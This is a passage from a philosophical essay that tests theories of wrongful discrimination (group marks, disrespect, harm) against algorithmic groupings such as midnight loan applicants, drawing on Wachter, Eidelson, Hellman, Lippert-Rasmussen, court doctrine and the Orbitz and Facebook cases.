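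Wachter concludes that algorithmic groups are very unlikely to count as stigmatised. Stigma requires people to know who is in a group and to hold some opinion of them, and nobody does this for groups defined by a pixel or a scrolling speed. Many of these groups also dissolve before a pattern of treatment can form. Membership in them, unlike sex, doesn't stay with a person from the job market to the housing market. Video gamers could still earn protection if they met the same kind of treatment across different settings for long enough, but a software-generated cluster could not if the software regrouped everybody before then.

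There is some evidence that developers don't want models to protect only historically disadvantaged groups. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a view based on group disadvantage is asymmetrical, because it covers women and Black people rather than people of every sex and race. OpenAI's 2025 Spec has the model leave "No white people" out of an ad for a roommate in Brooklyn. A model that had learned to protect only historically disadvantaged groups would have no obvious reason to do that. The example fits a principle against excluding people by race, whichever race is excluded.

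### Social salience and the green-eyed applicant

Salience is symmetrical in that way, and it has a precise statement. The philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Private Discrimination* (2006), gives a definition with three conditions. X discriminates against Y if:

1. X treats Y differently from Z, or from how X would treat Z;
2. the difference is disadvantageous to Y, or X believes that it is; and
3. what suitably explains the difference is that Y and Z belong to different socially salient groups, or that X believes they do.

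Lippert-Rasmussen counts a group as salient if being *perceived* as a member makes an important difference to how people deal with one another in many different settings. Salience comes in degrees. The test uses perceived membership because gay people in a homophobic society may hide their sexuality so well that it rarely affects how others treat them, while being taken for gay greatly affects how people are treated. Salience also differs from identity. Lippert-Rasmussen mentions South Africans who grew up thinking of themselves as white until the apartheid authorities discovered an ancestor and classified them as "coloured", a category that had meant nothing to them but now decided how the state treated them.

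Without the third condition, any odd preference would count as discrimination. If an employer favours applicants with green eyes, everyone else loses out because of a trait they can't change and that has no bearing on the work. Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't think "discrimination" is quite the word for this, because eye colour makes almost no difference anywhere else. The condition also explains why nobody complains of discrimination against the unqualified. Everybody is unqualified for something, so the unqualified aren't a distinct group of people.

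Eidelson (2015) rejects the salience condition. On this definition, discrimination depends on ascribing a property to one person and not to another, and any property will do. An employer who hires by hair colour discriminates, even in a country where hair colour has no social significance. *But some groups are more equal than others* agrees, and appeals to ordinary speech. If a boss sacked everyone whose first name began with F, few people would find it odd to call that discrimination. The 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that Eidelson's definition is too broad. Most murderers see some difference between their victims and other people, but we don't normally accuse them of discrimination as well. The entry suggests that the concept is useful because it picks out injustices that follow salient categories, and those have been among the most widespread and serious in history.

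The midnight applicants are plainly not salient on either definition, since people don't treat one another differently in everyday life for having applied at midnight. The people in cluster 14 are a stranger case. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that we are readier to speak of discrimination when people divide cleanly into groups, when each person belongs to only one, and when it is evident who belongs where. A clustering program can meet the first two conditions better than any human society does with race, since it can put every customer in exactly one cluster. But it is not at all evident who belongs to which cluster.

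### The genetic information law

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which the United States passed in 2008, is a good test of the salience condition. It restricts what employers and health insurers may do with people's genetic information. According to The DNA Exchange's *Is GINA Unjust?*, it passed the Senate 95 to 0 and the House 414 to 1. Someone who carries a gene that raises the risk of bowel cancer may be in perfect health, and neither they nor strangers can tell that they carry it without a test.

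Eidelson used the Act as a counterexample in a review of Solanke's book on stigma. According to Wachter's account of the argument, society hasn't traditionally stigmatised people with genetic predispositions, but treating them worse can still be discrimination, because nobody should have to suffer for bad luck at birth. If that is right, protection doesn't depend on stigma or salience.

Lippert-Rasmussen had drawn the opposite conclusion from insurers' use of genetic information. It appeared to be the only thing people called discrimination that didn't involve a salient group, and he preferred to give up the example and keep the requirement of a salient group. In his view, carriers are not a salient group, "at least not presently", so using their genes against them is unjust but not discriminatory. He thinks describing it this way loses nothing and may add some clarity. *Genetic Discrimination*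 (2007) instead counts the lack of a salient group against the standard account of discrimination, arguing that the account can't explain why differential treatment based on genes would be discriminatory.

The example is a little less clear-cut than either side suggests. Congress opened the Act with findings that cite the state laws, starting with Indiana's in 1907, under which doctors sterilised people with supposed genetic defects. The findings also mention the sickle cell screening programmes of the early 1970s, which targeted Black Americans and put some of them at a disadvantage at work. So the legislators did have a history in mind, and part of it was racial. But most of the people the Act protects, such as a white accountant with a gene for high cholesterol, have no connection with that history.

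Carriers have an immutable trait, but it isn't irrelevant to a health insurer, since the gene may well predict claims. They aren't a salient group, and their history of stigma is patchy. They therefore have one of the four marks, or one and a half if the patchy history counts as half. If one mark is enough, it is hard to exclude people born in odd-numbered years, since birth year is immutable too. If all four are required, the Act is a mistake or an anomaly, and protection for age also looks doubtful because age is often relevant.

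How a model extends protection to new groups would depend partly on which list its developer used in training. A list copied from American federal law would include genetic information, so the model would have to generalize from what race and sex have in common with a gene nobody can see. That common feature is more likely to be that people have these traits by luck than that the traits have a history of discrimination. A developer who copied the six grounds in the EU treaty article would be training on a more traditional set.

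### How three courts decide

Judges who work with open lists can't leave the matter there, because somebody is always standing in front of them with a new ground.

The equality clause in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms names nine or so grounds of discrimination after the words "in particular", and the Supreme Court adds others that it finds *analogous*. In *Andrews* (1989), a British lawyer living permanently in Canada met every requirement for practising in British Columbia except citizenship, and the court held that citizenship was an analogous ground. Justice Wilson reasoned that politicians could easily overlook the interests of non-citizens because they lacked political power. She also wrote that judges should consider a group's place in society as a whole, not only under the law in dispute. Justice La Forest added that people usually cannot control their citizenship.

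Ten years later, *Corbiere* (1999) made this more precise. Federal law allowed members of an Indian band to vote in band elections only if they lived on the reserve. The majority looked for a personal characteristic that is immutable or "changeable only at unacceptable cost to personal identity", and that often serves as the basis for stereotyped decisions. Living off the reserve was such a characteristic for band members, who might have left for lack of housing or work and who risked losing touch with their community. The judges said that the ordinary decision about where to live did not qualify. They also held that a ground, once recognised, stays recognised in every later case, which gives courts a good reason to recognise few.

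People grouped together because they apply for loans at midnight would lose at the Supreme Court of Canada, because they could apply during the day without giving up any part of their identity. People in Cluster 14 could perhaps claim that their membership is immutable, but there are no stereotypes about their group.

The European Court of Human Rights began with a fairly similar idea. In *Kjeldsen* (1976) it read "other status" as a personal characteristic that distinguishes people or groups from one another. It has since read the phrase much more broadly. The applicant in *Clift v United Kingdom* (2010) was serving eighteen years in prison. Prisoners with fixed sentences of fifteen years or more needed a minister's approval for early release, even after the Parole Board had recommended it, while those with shorter sentences or life sentences did not. The court accepted the length of his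 sentence as a status. It held that a status didn't have to be innate, and it was not persuaded that a status had to exist independently of the treatment the applicant was objecting to.

That last point fits algorithmic groups well, since many of them exist only inside the system that disadvantages them. But recognition helps an applicant less in Strasbourg than in Ottawa. The state must then justify the difference in treatment, and it generally has more room to do so for a newly recognised status than for race or sex. Article 14 also applies only where the facts fall within the scope of another Convention right, and it binds states rather than banks, so the man with the rejected loan application would need a different court.

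South Africa's Constitutional Court set out its test in *Harksen v Lane* (1997). When a person became insolvent, the law also took control of the property of their husband or wife, who had to prove ownership to get it back. Mrs Harksen, whose husband had gone bankrupt, objected. The court's test runs in stages:

- If a law treats categories of people differently, the difference must have a rational connection with a legitimate government purpose.
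- A difference based on a listed ground is discrimination. A difference based on anything else is discrimination if the ground rests on attributes with "the potential to impair the fundamental human dignity" of people, or to affect them in a comparably serious way.
- The court presumes that discrimination on a listed ground is unfair. On an unlisted ground the complainant has to prove unfairness, mainly by showing its impact. The judges consider the complainants' position in society, including past disadvantage, along with the purpose of the law and how badly it affects their interests.
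- If the discrimination is unfair, the state may still try to justify it under the constitution's general clause on limiting rights.

Mrs Harksen's claim failed at the third stage. The majority agreed that being the solvent spouse of an insolvent person was a ground of the right kind, but found the discrimination not unfair because such spouses were not a vulnerable group and the burden on them wasn't serious enough. A statute of 2000 applies a similar test to unlisted grounds in private dealings, so a South African bank has to consider those grounds too.

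History is only one consideration among several in this test, and immutability isn't part of it. The judges ask whether a distinction could injure people's dignity or do them comparably serious harm. Sorting bank applicants by the hour they applied doesn't seem to degrade anyone. Whether it could harm them as seriously depends on how many banks do it and what the applicants lose.

### If a group has none of the marks

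Wachter finds that algorithmic groups typically have none of the four marks. Someone might conclude that these groups don't need protection, because the marks rightly separate the injustices that have ruined whole populations from the ordinary unfairness of falling on the wrong side of a rule. On this view, a lender has to draw lines somewhere, and a ten-point penalty for applying at midnight is far less serious than apartheid.

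Wachter draws the other conclusion, because these groups stand to lose the same things as listed groups, namely jobs, loans, schooling and the ability to plan a life. Only the way they lose them is new. On her view, the marks usually accompany the wrong and helped people find it, but the wrong can occur without them.

Lippert-Rasmussen, who built social salience into his definition of discrimination, nonetheless finds it "very hard to see how social salience could be morally relevant". He reaches this view by comparing racial discrimination against African Americans with an otherwise comparable case of treating people badly because they, or some distant ancestor, came from Inverness. Hatred, harm and crazy ideas about supremacy tend to accompany discrimination against salient groups, but they need not. His own account of why discrimination is wrong rests on harm.

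His reasons for not worrying much about the green-eyes employer also depend on circumstances. The rejected applicants can find work elsewhere because few employers share the quirk, and if they learn why they were rejected, they will decide the employer was an oddball and think no less of themselves. The midnight applicants may have no other lender to turn to if all the lenders in their city buy the same scoring software. Since nobody tells them about the deduction, they can't dismiss it as one bank's eccentricity, and may well conclude that something is wrong with their finances. They would then suffer the injury that salience normally indicates, without being a salient group.

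This does not settle what a model should look for instead, because the marks may not all be symptoms of the same thing. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) still ties the kind of discrimination that interests him to salient groups. He finds that the main accounts of what makes it wrong, based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations, all explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain the familiar cases, and he doubts that any single account is enough.

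Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as "discrimination". The philosopher Sophia Moreau, as Wachter reports, holds that mistreating a random collection of people can be a failure to treat them as equals without being wrongful discrimination in the legal sense. Lippert-Rasmussen says much the same about carriers of a gene. In court, there is a case only if the treatment counts as discrimination. The classification matters less to a model asked to deduct the ten points, since it can still object that the deduction is unjust. But it could affect how far the model may take its objection. No bank could switch off OpenAI's 2025 rule against discriminating on protected traits. If the model finds the deduction unjust but not discriminatory, it may be entitled to tell the analyst so, and then have to apply it.

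## Disrespect and demeaning treatment

The four marks all describe groups. Another approach looks at how a decision-maker regards the individual, and treats discrimination as a kind of disrespect. A model that adopted this principle would need to work out whether taking ten points off people who apply for loans at midnight is disrespectful, not whether those people resemble a religious minority. The American legal philosophers Larry Alexander, Deborah Hellman and Benjamin Eidelson have explained what makes treatment disrespectful, and their answers lead to different verdicts on the bank.

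### Believing that some people matter less

Alexander (1992), in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong*, traced the wrong to the discriminator's belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, discrimination is disrespectful when someone acts on a false judgment that another person, or everyone in that person's group, has less moral worth. This can happen without leaving the victim worse off. Suppose a sexist employer fires a woman and convincingly claims that her work was poor. She soon finds a better-paid job, nobody ever learns the real reason, and women in general are no worse off. He still seems to have wronged her, which is hard to explain in terms of harm.

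On Alexander's view, whether the bank's deduction is wrong depends on why somebody wanted it. It is wrong if a manager asked for it because he thinks people who are up at two in the morning are inferior. If he based it on the figures of 8% and 5% in a table, it isn't wrong in that way, though the nurse coming off a shift loses ten points in both cases.

Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that the false belief is what matters. He imagines that animals have the same moral status as humans and that two scientists carry out painful experiments on them. One scientist thinks animals have a lower status, while the other knows they have equal status and experiments on them anyway. Only the first has a false belief, but the second is hardly more respectful.

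Alexander later gave up the account. By 2015 he had accepted a view associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that a person's reasons generally don't decide whether an act is permissible. Pulling a stranger out of a river is permissible even if the rescuer does it in the hope of a reward. By the same reasoning, the sexist employer has a bad character, but firing the woman was permissible if it harmed nobody. Scanlon, however, treats discrimination as an exception.

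A model that learned Alexander's original principle would look for contempt. It would help an analyst who wants a better forecast but object to one who wants to keep out "that sort of person". But the model sees only what people write to it, and an analyst who despises the applicants can leave that out. The principle also gives the model little to check in its own decisions. Wachter argues that only the people who develop or deploy an algorithm, not the algorithm itself, can hold an attitude of moral superiority. Whether language models have anything like beliefs about people's worth is a harder question, and a rule against discrimination shouldn't depend on the answer.

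### Demeaning people without meaning to

Hellman (2008) argues in *When is Discrimination Wrong?* that distinguishing between people by their traits is wrong when it demeans any of them. Whether it does depends on the social context, not on the decision-maker's attitude or intentions, or on how the people affected feel about it.

Hellman takes an example from Nelson Mandela's autobiography. Under apartheid, black prisoners had to wear shorts, while white and Asian prisoners wore long trousers. Reinhardt's *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* explains why this was demeaning. British colonists had brought to South Africa the English upper-class custom of dressing small boys, but not men, in shorts, so the rule treated grown men as children. On Hellman's view, the rule would have demeaned them even if the official who ordered the uniforms had chosen shorts because they were practical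 in the heat.

Hellman adds that people can demean only those over whom they have some social power, as an employer has over an employee. The philosopher Sophia Moreau offers the counterexample of a male student who keeps a woman out of his study group because of her sex. He has no more power than she does, but he has demeaned her. Reinhardt also rejects the power requirement, arguing that the history of a category often already shows who had power over whom, and that people can demean their equals.

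More fundamentally, Eidelson doubts that breaking a social convention is wrong in itself. A tourist might use a slur without knowing what it means. If the word hurts someone, or the tourist should have known better, the hurt or the carelessness explains what was wrong. If neither is true, it isn't clear that the tourist did anything wrong. Some defenders of views like Hellman's reply that the meaning of an act depends on the attitude an observer could reasonably attribute to the person in the circumstances, not simply on local convention, so the tourist might be excused.

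A language model is fairly well equipped to apply Hellman's principle because it has learned from a great deal of writing about what people find insulting and why. Its training could have covered the shorts. It could also recognize that "No parents" in a roommate ad doesn't rank parents below other people. But her principle, like one based on historical disadvantage, gives the model little reason to leave "No white people" out of the other ad, partly because someone with a spare room in Brooklyn has little power over the strangers who read it.

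The Stanford entry compares firing someone for being a woman with firing someone for the number of syllables in her surname, and only the first carries a demeaning message. The midnight deduction is much more like the second. Cluster 14 is even further from the first, because its members share no trait that people have held opinions about.

### Taking account of the person

Eidelson holds that disrespect lies in how someone reaches a decision. A decision-maker should recognise that the person affected has the same moral standing as anyone else, and give that fact proper weight in deciding what to do. That means making an effort to find out the person's interests and not discounting them without justification. The animal experimenters both fail to do this, whatever they believe about animals' status, because neither gives the animals' interests equal weight.

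People are also autonomous. They make choices, and over time those choices partly make them who they are. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson argues that this is what gives being an individual its moral importance. To judge someone's character while ignoring their choices is like assessing a work of art while ignoring everything the artist did to the raw materials. He sets two conditions for treating a person as an individual:

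- **The character condition.** A decision-maker must give reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has shaped their own life, where that evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
- **The agency condition.** Predictions about the person's choices must leave room for them to decide for themselves what to do next.

Neither condition refers to race, history or any kind of group. Eidelson gives the example of an employer who rejects a job applicant over a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation, treating the applicant's efforts to change as though they never happened. In the passages of his 2015 book that Wachter quotes, he writes that a person could commit the same wrong over someone's favourite colour, and that what counts as disrespect in this sense is "just not up to a culture to decide".

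Eidelson also accepts a second, conventional sense of disrespect, though the more basic kind can occur without any convention. When a child on the subway raises a middle finger at a stranger, the gesture is disrespectful in the conventional sense even if the child doesn't know what it means. Much of what Hellman describes would be disrespect of this kind. Eidelson thinks it can matter a good deal because it hurts people and damages relationships, and anyone who cares about them will take that into account.

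Eidelson's account can cover the people in cluster 14, but it protects them less than they might expect, because he says that respect never requires anyone to ignore true and relevant facts. He is writing about American constitutional law, and uses this point against judges who think the government disrespects people whenever it considers their race. In his view, an admissions officer may even have to consider an applicant's race to understand what they have achieved. By the same reasoning, the bank may consider the hour, provided it also considers what the applicant has done.

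Suppose two people both applied at 2 a.m. One has paid rent on time for ten years, and the other missed three loan payments last spring. If the model gives them both 60 because of the hour, it has treated them only as late-night applicants. If it gives them final scores of 85 and 40, it has probably met the character condition, even though both scores include a ten-point deduction for the hour.

### Whether anyone can judge without generalising

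People who object to the deduction often say that the bank should judge each applicant as an individual. Wachter cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's general answer to such complaints, which is that every assessment of an individual relies on some generalisation. Ten years of paid rent counts in someone's favour only because people who have paid reliably in the past usually go on doing so. A loan officer who interviews each applicant in person also generalises from other people who gave similar answers or seemed similarly nervous.

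Lippert-Rasmussen makes a similar point. As Wachter describes his side of the argument, judging people individually can even be worse than relying on statistics. For example, a minimum voting age excludes some sensible sixteen-year-olds, but judging individually would require officials to decide which citizens are competent to vote.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that treating people as individuals means doing without generalisations, but Eidelson does not think so. *Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson 2013) already said that the requirement leaves room for inductive generalisation. His later article explains the confusion by separating a thin sense of the phrase from a thick one.

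In the thin sense, treating people as individuals means deciding case by case with detailed information. The football manager Harry Redknapp did this when he made exceptions to his training rules for particular players. A town can do the same with dogs by testing each one's temperament instead of banning certain breeds. Whether the extra detail is worth having depends on how hard it is to get and how much the mistakes matter. In the thick sense, the phrase means respecting someone's individuality, which is owed to people but not to dogs. Eidelson quotes a woman who wished her doctor had treated her "as an individual and not as my weight". Her complaint was that the doctor behaved as if there were nothing else to her, and more measurements wouldn't have answered it.

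The distinction deals with Schauer's argument because the character condition governs which evidence the bank must include and still allows it to generalise from that evidence. But the condition covers only evidence that is relevant and reasonably available. If the bank sends the model only a cluster label, the model has no record of the applicant's choices, so it can't violate the condition by ignoring them. A lender could then satisfy Eidelson's condition by collecting less information about people. To prevent this, we would have to say that the bank should have looked for more evidence, and how hard it should have looked depends partly on what the applicant stands to lose.

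The philosopher Jorgensen interprets the demand to be treated as an individual differently. Writing about police use of crime statistics, Jorgensen argues that citizens must be able to anticipate which variables the authorities will use to predict their behaviour, and act to avoid them. If the same requirement applies to banks, the midnight deduction fails it because nobody told the applicants about the deduction, however carefully the model reads the rest of the file.

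### What each account would have a model learn

Of the three principles, only Eidelson's gives a model something to do for a group that has no name. A model following it checks whether its own decision takes the applicant's interests and record into account. A model following Alexander's principle looks at the user's attitude, and one following Hellman's looks at what the treatment means in a particular society.

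Developers would also have to test for them differently. OpenAI's Mike and Maria example changes the trait and checks that the grade stays the same. That is a poor test of Eidelson's principle, which allows the hour someone applies to affect their score. A better test would keep the hour the same and change the applicant's record. If ten years of paid rent barely moves the score of somebody who applied at 2 a.m., but moves a daytime applicant's score a lot, the model is discounting the first applicant's record because of the hour.

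### Sorting that nobody notices

All three accounts developed from cases of people mistreating other people. In *An Analytic Challenge*, Zarsky (2018) examines how well the usual justifications for anti-discrimination law, including the argument that discrimination is demeaning, apply to predictive analytics. According to Wachter, Zarsky questions whether an automatic process demeans people by sorting them into groups. The public may not feel insulted either, partly because it doesn't know the sorting is happening. He also asks whether a bank has much power over someone in a single encounter, though he thinks the answer changes if one company dominates the market and people have nowhere else to go.

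Wachter largely accepts this. A lender can use dog ownership to allocate loans without believing that dog owners are worth less than other people. She concludes that sorting people into algorithmic groups doesn't involve the moral wrong that discrimination law traditionally targets, which is one of her reasons for proposing a new theory of harm.

The objection combines two claims. The first, that nobody notices, matters less than it seems to, since the woman whose sexist employer hid his reasons didn't notice either. On Hellman's account, people can be demeaned without feeling demeaned. Reinhardt considers this an advantage because algorithms are opaque and those affected often don't know how the system has classified them. Reinhardt also welcomes that the account doesn't require intention, since machine learning can produce demeaning patterns that no developer planned.

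Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, applies a slightly modified version of Eidelson's theory to automated decisions and concludes that, in a limited range of cases, algorithmic discrimination may be morally neutral if it is secret. Sahlgren calls this conclusion striking but defends it, arguing that secrecy is objectionable for other reasons, such as its effect on trust and accountability. He also thinks that disadvantaging people by traits with no social significance may be unobjectionable. This is compatible with Eidelson's remark about favourite colours, since any trait can be a basis for disrespect without always being one.

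The other claim is that sorting by an unnamed pattern expresses nothing, and Hellman has no good reply to it on behalf of cluster 14. An insult that nobody hears may still be an insult, but it has to express something insulting. Eidelson's account isn't affected in the same way, because basic disrespect depends on which reasons a decision-maker weighed and doesn't have to express anything.

His account requires a decision-maker, though, and in a bank it can be hard to find one. The developers train a model to predict default, an analyst approves the hour of application as an input, and a manager signs the contract. Perhaps nobody thinks about the people who apply at night. One reply is that this failure to consider them is itself disrespectful. An institution can disregard people even when none of its staff have anything against them, if it has arranged its work so that nobody considers how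 a decision affects them.

Even some of the critics lend this reply support. Zarsky allows that failing to prevent discrimination could be demeaning, at least in obvious cases. Wachter says that a company that doesn't test for bias might be deliberately ignoring it, although she thinks the damage is usually a side effect of trying to make a process more efficient. An example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, whom she cites, makes side effects look less innocent. Residents form a committee to discourage Black people from moving into their neighbourhood, purely because they fear that house prices will fall. Arneson still considers this wrongful discrimination. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, add that people can use an algorithm to "launder" their agency, distancing themselves from a morally suspect act by letting a system carry it out.

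Our bank seems open to the charge of disregard. It checked that its midnight applicants matched everyone else on the listed traits, it knows that 92 in 100 of them would repay, and it has arranged things so that none of them will hear about the deduction. But suppose it now holds a meeting, weighs the harm that losing ten points could do to these people against the losses it avoids, and keeps the deduction. It would be hard to still call this disregard. Under the reply, then, the applicants have a claim to somebody's attention, which is less than a claim to the ten points.

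### Models that explain themselves

Zarsky and Wachter wrote about systems that usually produce a score or a category. A bank can ask a language model to write a sentence explaining the score, and that sentence can express disrespect.

The model might write, "Applications completed at this hour default slightly more often than others," which is hard to read as an insult. Or it might write, "People who leave their finances until the middle of the night tend to be irresponsible." The ten points are the same, but with the second sentence a lender is telling an applicant what kind of person they are, with no evidence about them. Whether this demeans the applicant in Hellman's sense is debatable, since calling people irresponsible isn't quite the same as saying that they matter less. But her account can at least be used to assess such a remark, unlike a bare number. The remark would also easily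 meet her condition about power if the bank copied it into thousands of rejection letters.

Cluster 14 may be at more risk from this than the midnight applicants. Its members have nothing in common that can be described in ordinary terms, so a model that has to justify a low score could make up a description, such as "behavioural pattern suggests impulsiveness". This would attach a stereotype to a label that previously meant nothing. A developer could reduce this risk by training the model to say that it doesn't know why the cluster predicts default.

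For Eidelson's account, written reasons are useful mainly as evidence. If an explanation covers the hour at length but omits ten years of paid rent, we have grounds to think the model ignored the applicant's record. But a model can mention the rent even when the rent had no effect on the score, so the explanation can't replace the test of changing the record and checking whether the score changes.

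### Expensive hotels for Mac users

In June 2012, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the travel site Orbitz had found that Mac users spent up to 30% more a night on hotels than Windows users. Orbitz had begun to show Mac users different and sometimes costlier hotels. It confirmed that it was experimenting with which hotels it displayed, but said it didn't offer the same room to different people at different prices. Anyone could also sort the results by price. People often retell the story as if Orbitz had charged Mac users more for the same room.

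By the company's account, a Mac user who looked for the cheapest room would have found it at the same price as everyone else. The practice disadvantaged people who booked from the top of the page without checking further.

None of the three accounts gives much reason to object to Orbitz's ranking. Nobody at Orbitz had to think that Mac users mattered less, and if the ranking implied anything about them, it was that they had money. Wachter notes Zarsky's point that even small price differences can have symbolic importance, but the implication here is rather flattering. Steering people with cheap phones towards worse hotels would be different, because assumptions about poverty have a demeaning history. Eidelson's character condition applies a little better. If a customer had booked budget hotels through Orbitz for years, those bookings were much better evidence of what that person wanted than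 the make of their computer, and the site should have used them. But the order of a list of hotels matters so little that it is hard to call ignoring this evidence disrespectful. A model designing such a ranking might reasonably suggest using past bookings, and build the ranking even if the suggestion is rejected.

### Teenagers who feel worthless

The Facebook case is more serious, but its facts are less certain. On 1 May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked internal document in which Facebook staff described how the company could tell from young people's activity when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "worthless". Some of the users were as young as fourteen. According to many later accounts, Facebook let advertisers target these teenagers when they felt worst.

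Facebook called the article's premise misleading. It said that it had no tools for targeting people by their emotional state and that nobody had used the research to target advertisements. It said an Australian researcher had done the analysis, using anonymous and aggregated data, to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It admitted that the research hadn't gone through its normal review. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at the company, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that Facebook did share such information with advertisers. Meta, as the company is now called, said her testimony was false.

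Facebook admits doing the analysis but denies the targeting. Wachter lists "sad teens" among the groups that companies already use for purposes such as advertising, but her source is an *MIT Technology Review* article whose headline is a question about whether Facebook was doing this.

If Facebook's version is correct, it is doubtful that this was discrimination. Under the Stanford entry's basic definition, discrimination requires disadvantaging a person because of a trait, and a summary of anonymous data for marketers doesn't treat one teenager differently from another. There may still be good reasons to object to the research, such as the age of its subjects.

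If Wynn-Williams is correct, the three accounts have different implications for this case. An advertiser who shows beauty products to a girl because she feels worthless may have no opinion about her moral worth, so Alexander's principle could fail to cover it. Hellman's principle fits better here than it did for cluster 14, since "worthless" has a painful meaning and a large company has obvious power over a fourteen-year-old. But the girl used that word, or one like it, to describe her own feelings. The advertiser doesn't have to agree with her, and the advertisement might be full of compliments.

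Eidelson's account best explains why this is wrong. The girl's distress is a reason to be careful with her, but the advertiser treats it only as a sign that she might buy something and gives her interests hardly any weight. The advertiser also takes advantage of a moment when she is less able to choose well, which shows little respect for her agency. A model that had learned this principle would have grounds to refuse if a marketing team asked it to write advertisements for teenagers in that state, whether or not "sad" appeared on any list of protected groups. It would have the same grounds if every teenager in the country felt worthless and the company treated them all alike, so its objection wouldn't depend on the company singling out a group.

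## Harm and unequal standing

Harm-based accounts hold that discrimination is wrong because it deprives people of jobs, loans and self-respect. If an advertiser exploited a girl's distress to sell her beauty products, for example, she would be worse off whatever the advertiser thought of her. On this view, the bank's ten-point deduction is as bad as its effects on the people who apply at midnight, so a model needs some information about their lives to judge it.

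### Counting some losses for more

Lippert-Rasmussen builds his account on a principle he takes from the philosopher Richard Arneson. We should maximise moral value, and a gain for someone, or a loss avoided, has more moral value:

- the more well-being it involves;
- the lower the person's lifetime expectation of well-being was beforehand; and
- the more the person deserves it.

The second clause makes the principle *prioritarian*, meaning that it gives priority to people who are worse off. How badly off someone is depends on their whole lifetime, so a banker having a bad month doesn't count. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) has since suggested that the account may rest on three separate values, because none of the clauses reduces to another. A developer might want to leave out the third, because few people would want a bank to use software to decide what they deserve.

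Leaving aside what people deserve, if each refused loan lowers a person's well-being by 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, ten refusals cause a total loss of 30 points, whoever bears it. A measure that gives priority to the worse off can count each point lost above 50 once, each point between 20 and 50 twice, and each point below 20 four times.

| Who loses | Points lost | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
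| Ten people at 80, refused once each | 30 | 30 |
| Ten people at 30, refused once each | 30 | 60 |
| Two people at 30, refused five times each | 30 | 80 |

The two people in the last row drop from 30 to 15. Each loses ten points that count double and five that count four times, for a weighted loss of 40 each. A utilitarian, who adds up well-being, would rank all three rows equally. These weights are invented, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks we can set such weights only roughly and by intuition, but any weights that rise steadily as people get worse off would give the same order.

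The table assigns the same loss to every refusal. If the fifth refusal causes a loss of 6 points because there is no other lender to try, the weighted loss in the last row rises to 104. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks a single act of discrimination may do almost no harm, but that the harm from each further act can rise steeply after a certain number. He therefore applies the principle to series of acts as well as single ones. A lender may be taking part in a very harmful series even if its own refusal does little damage.

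The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty with this that a person may contribute too little to the pattern to be held responsible for it. That excuse is weaker for a language model, since copies of it may be scoring applications at fifty banks. If the banks all send it the time each application was made and it marks people down for applying at night, it produces much of the pattern by itself.

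Arneson's own writing on discrimination is harder to classify. In *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, Arneson (2006) traces the wrong to unwarranted hostility or prejudice, which sounds like an account based on disrespect. But he is working out what someone with a rights-based morality should think, and says he wouldn't ultimately endorse that morality. He opens with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which people object only to being a racial minority in their own neighbourhood. As they move over the years, the city becomes sharply segregated. Poor Black children may then lose contact with neighbours who could have helped them succeed, though perhaps nobody who moved did anything wrong. Arneson thinks preventing this harm could justify a law against housing discrimination. By the same reasoning, preventing harm could justify a rule against the midnight deduction even if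 everyone at the bank is blameless.

### When a mistake hurts some people more

In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen applies the harm account to indirect discrimination by software. Thomsen argues that neither equal rates of favourable results nor equal accuracy across groups matters in itself, though many computer scientists use these measures to look for unfairness.

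Thomsen's examples concern a hospital program that classifies tumours as malignant or benign. If half of one group's tumours are malignant and only a fifth of another's, a perfect program will diagnose cancer more often in the first group, and the hospital could equalise the rates only by misdiagnosing people. If the program is right 99% of the time for the majority and 95% for a minority, and nobody can improve its accuracy for the minority, making it worse for the majority would produce equality but help no one. Unequal rates can be a sign of avoidable mistakes, but on Thomsen's view the objection is to the harm those mistakes cause.

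We need to ask what each result does to the person who gets it. At the hospital, any mistake is bad for the patient. In a parole decision, a prisoner benefits from being wrongly rated low risk and suffers from being correctly rated high risk. Lending falls in between, because a loan someone can't repay may do them no good.

Thomsen's account is hardest to defend when the number of people who lose out is fixed. If a university has 100 places, retraining the program that ranks applicants changes who misses out, but not how many. Thomsen calls this the "musical chairs" objection. The account seems to imply that a program that turned away mostly minority applicants would do no more harm than any other.

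He replies that people differ in how badly a rejection hurts them, and that members of minorities often have less to fall back on, so moving rejections onto them increases the total harm. He adds that unequal treatment can itself do harm. If a hospital used software to diagnose one group and flipped coins to diagnose another, people in the second group would feel humiliated when they found out, and others might take it as evidence that they mattered less.

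These replies work for familiar minorities but less well for the midnight applicants. If those applicants are no poorer than other people and never learn of the deduction, moving refusals onto them adds no harm on Thomsen's account.

### Gaps between groups

Some accounts look at the position of whole groups. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Khaitan holds that discrimination law exists to reduce gaps in advantage between social groups, so that their members are freer and better off. The disadvantage must be pervasive, abiding and substantial, and his test for admitting new groups is based on these three conditions. The law does this by placing duties on the state and on private bodies such as employers, as long as the duties don't burden them unduly. Because Khaitan is justifying a system of law, a particular refusal can break the rules without measurably widening any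 gap.

Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, apply a similar idea to software. They start from theories that locate racism in unequal structures of power, which can persist without racist intentions. On their account, using an algorithm is racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to the existing racial hierarchy. Suppose a company has promoted few Black employees because of racism, and trains a hiring program on its records. The program's forecasts might be equally accurate for every group and still favour white applicants.

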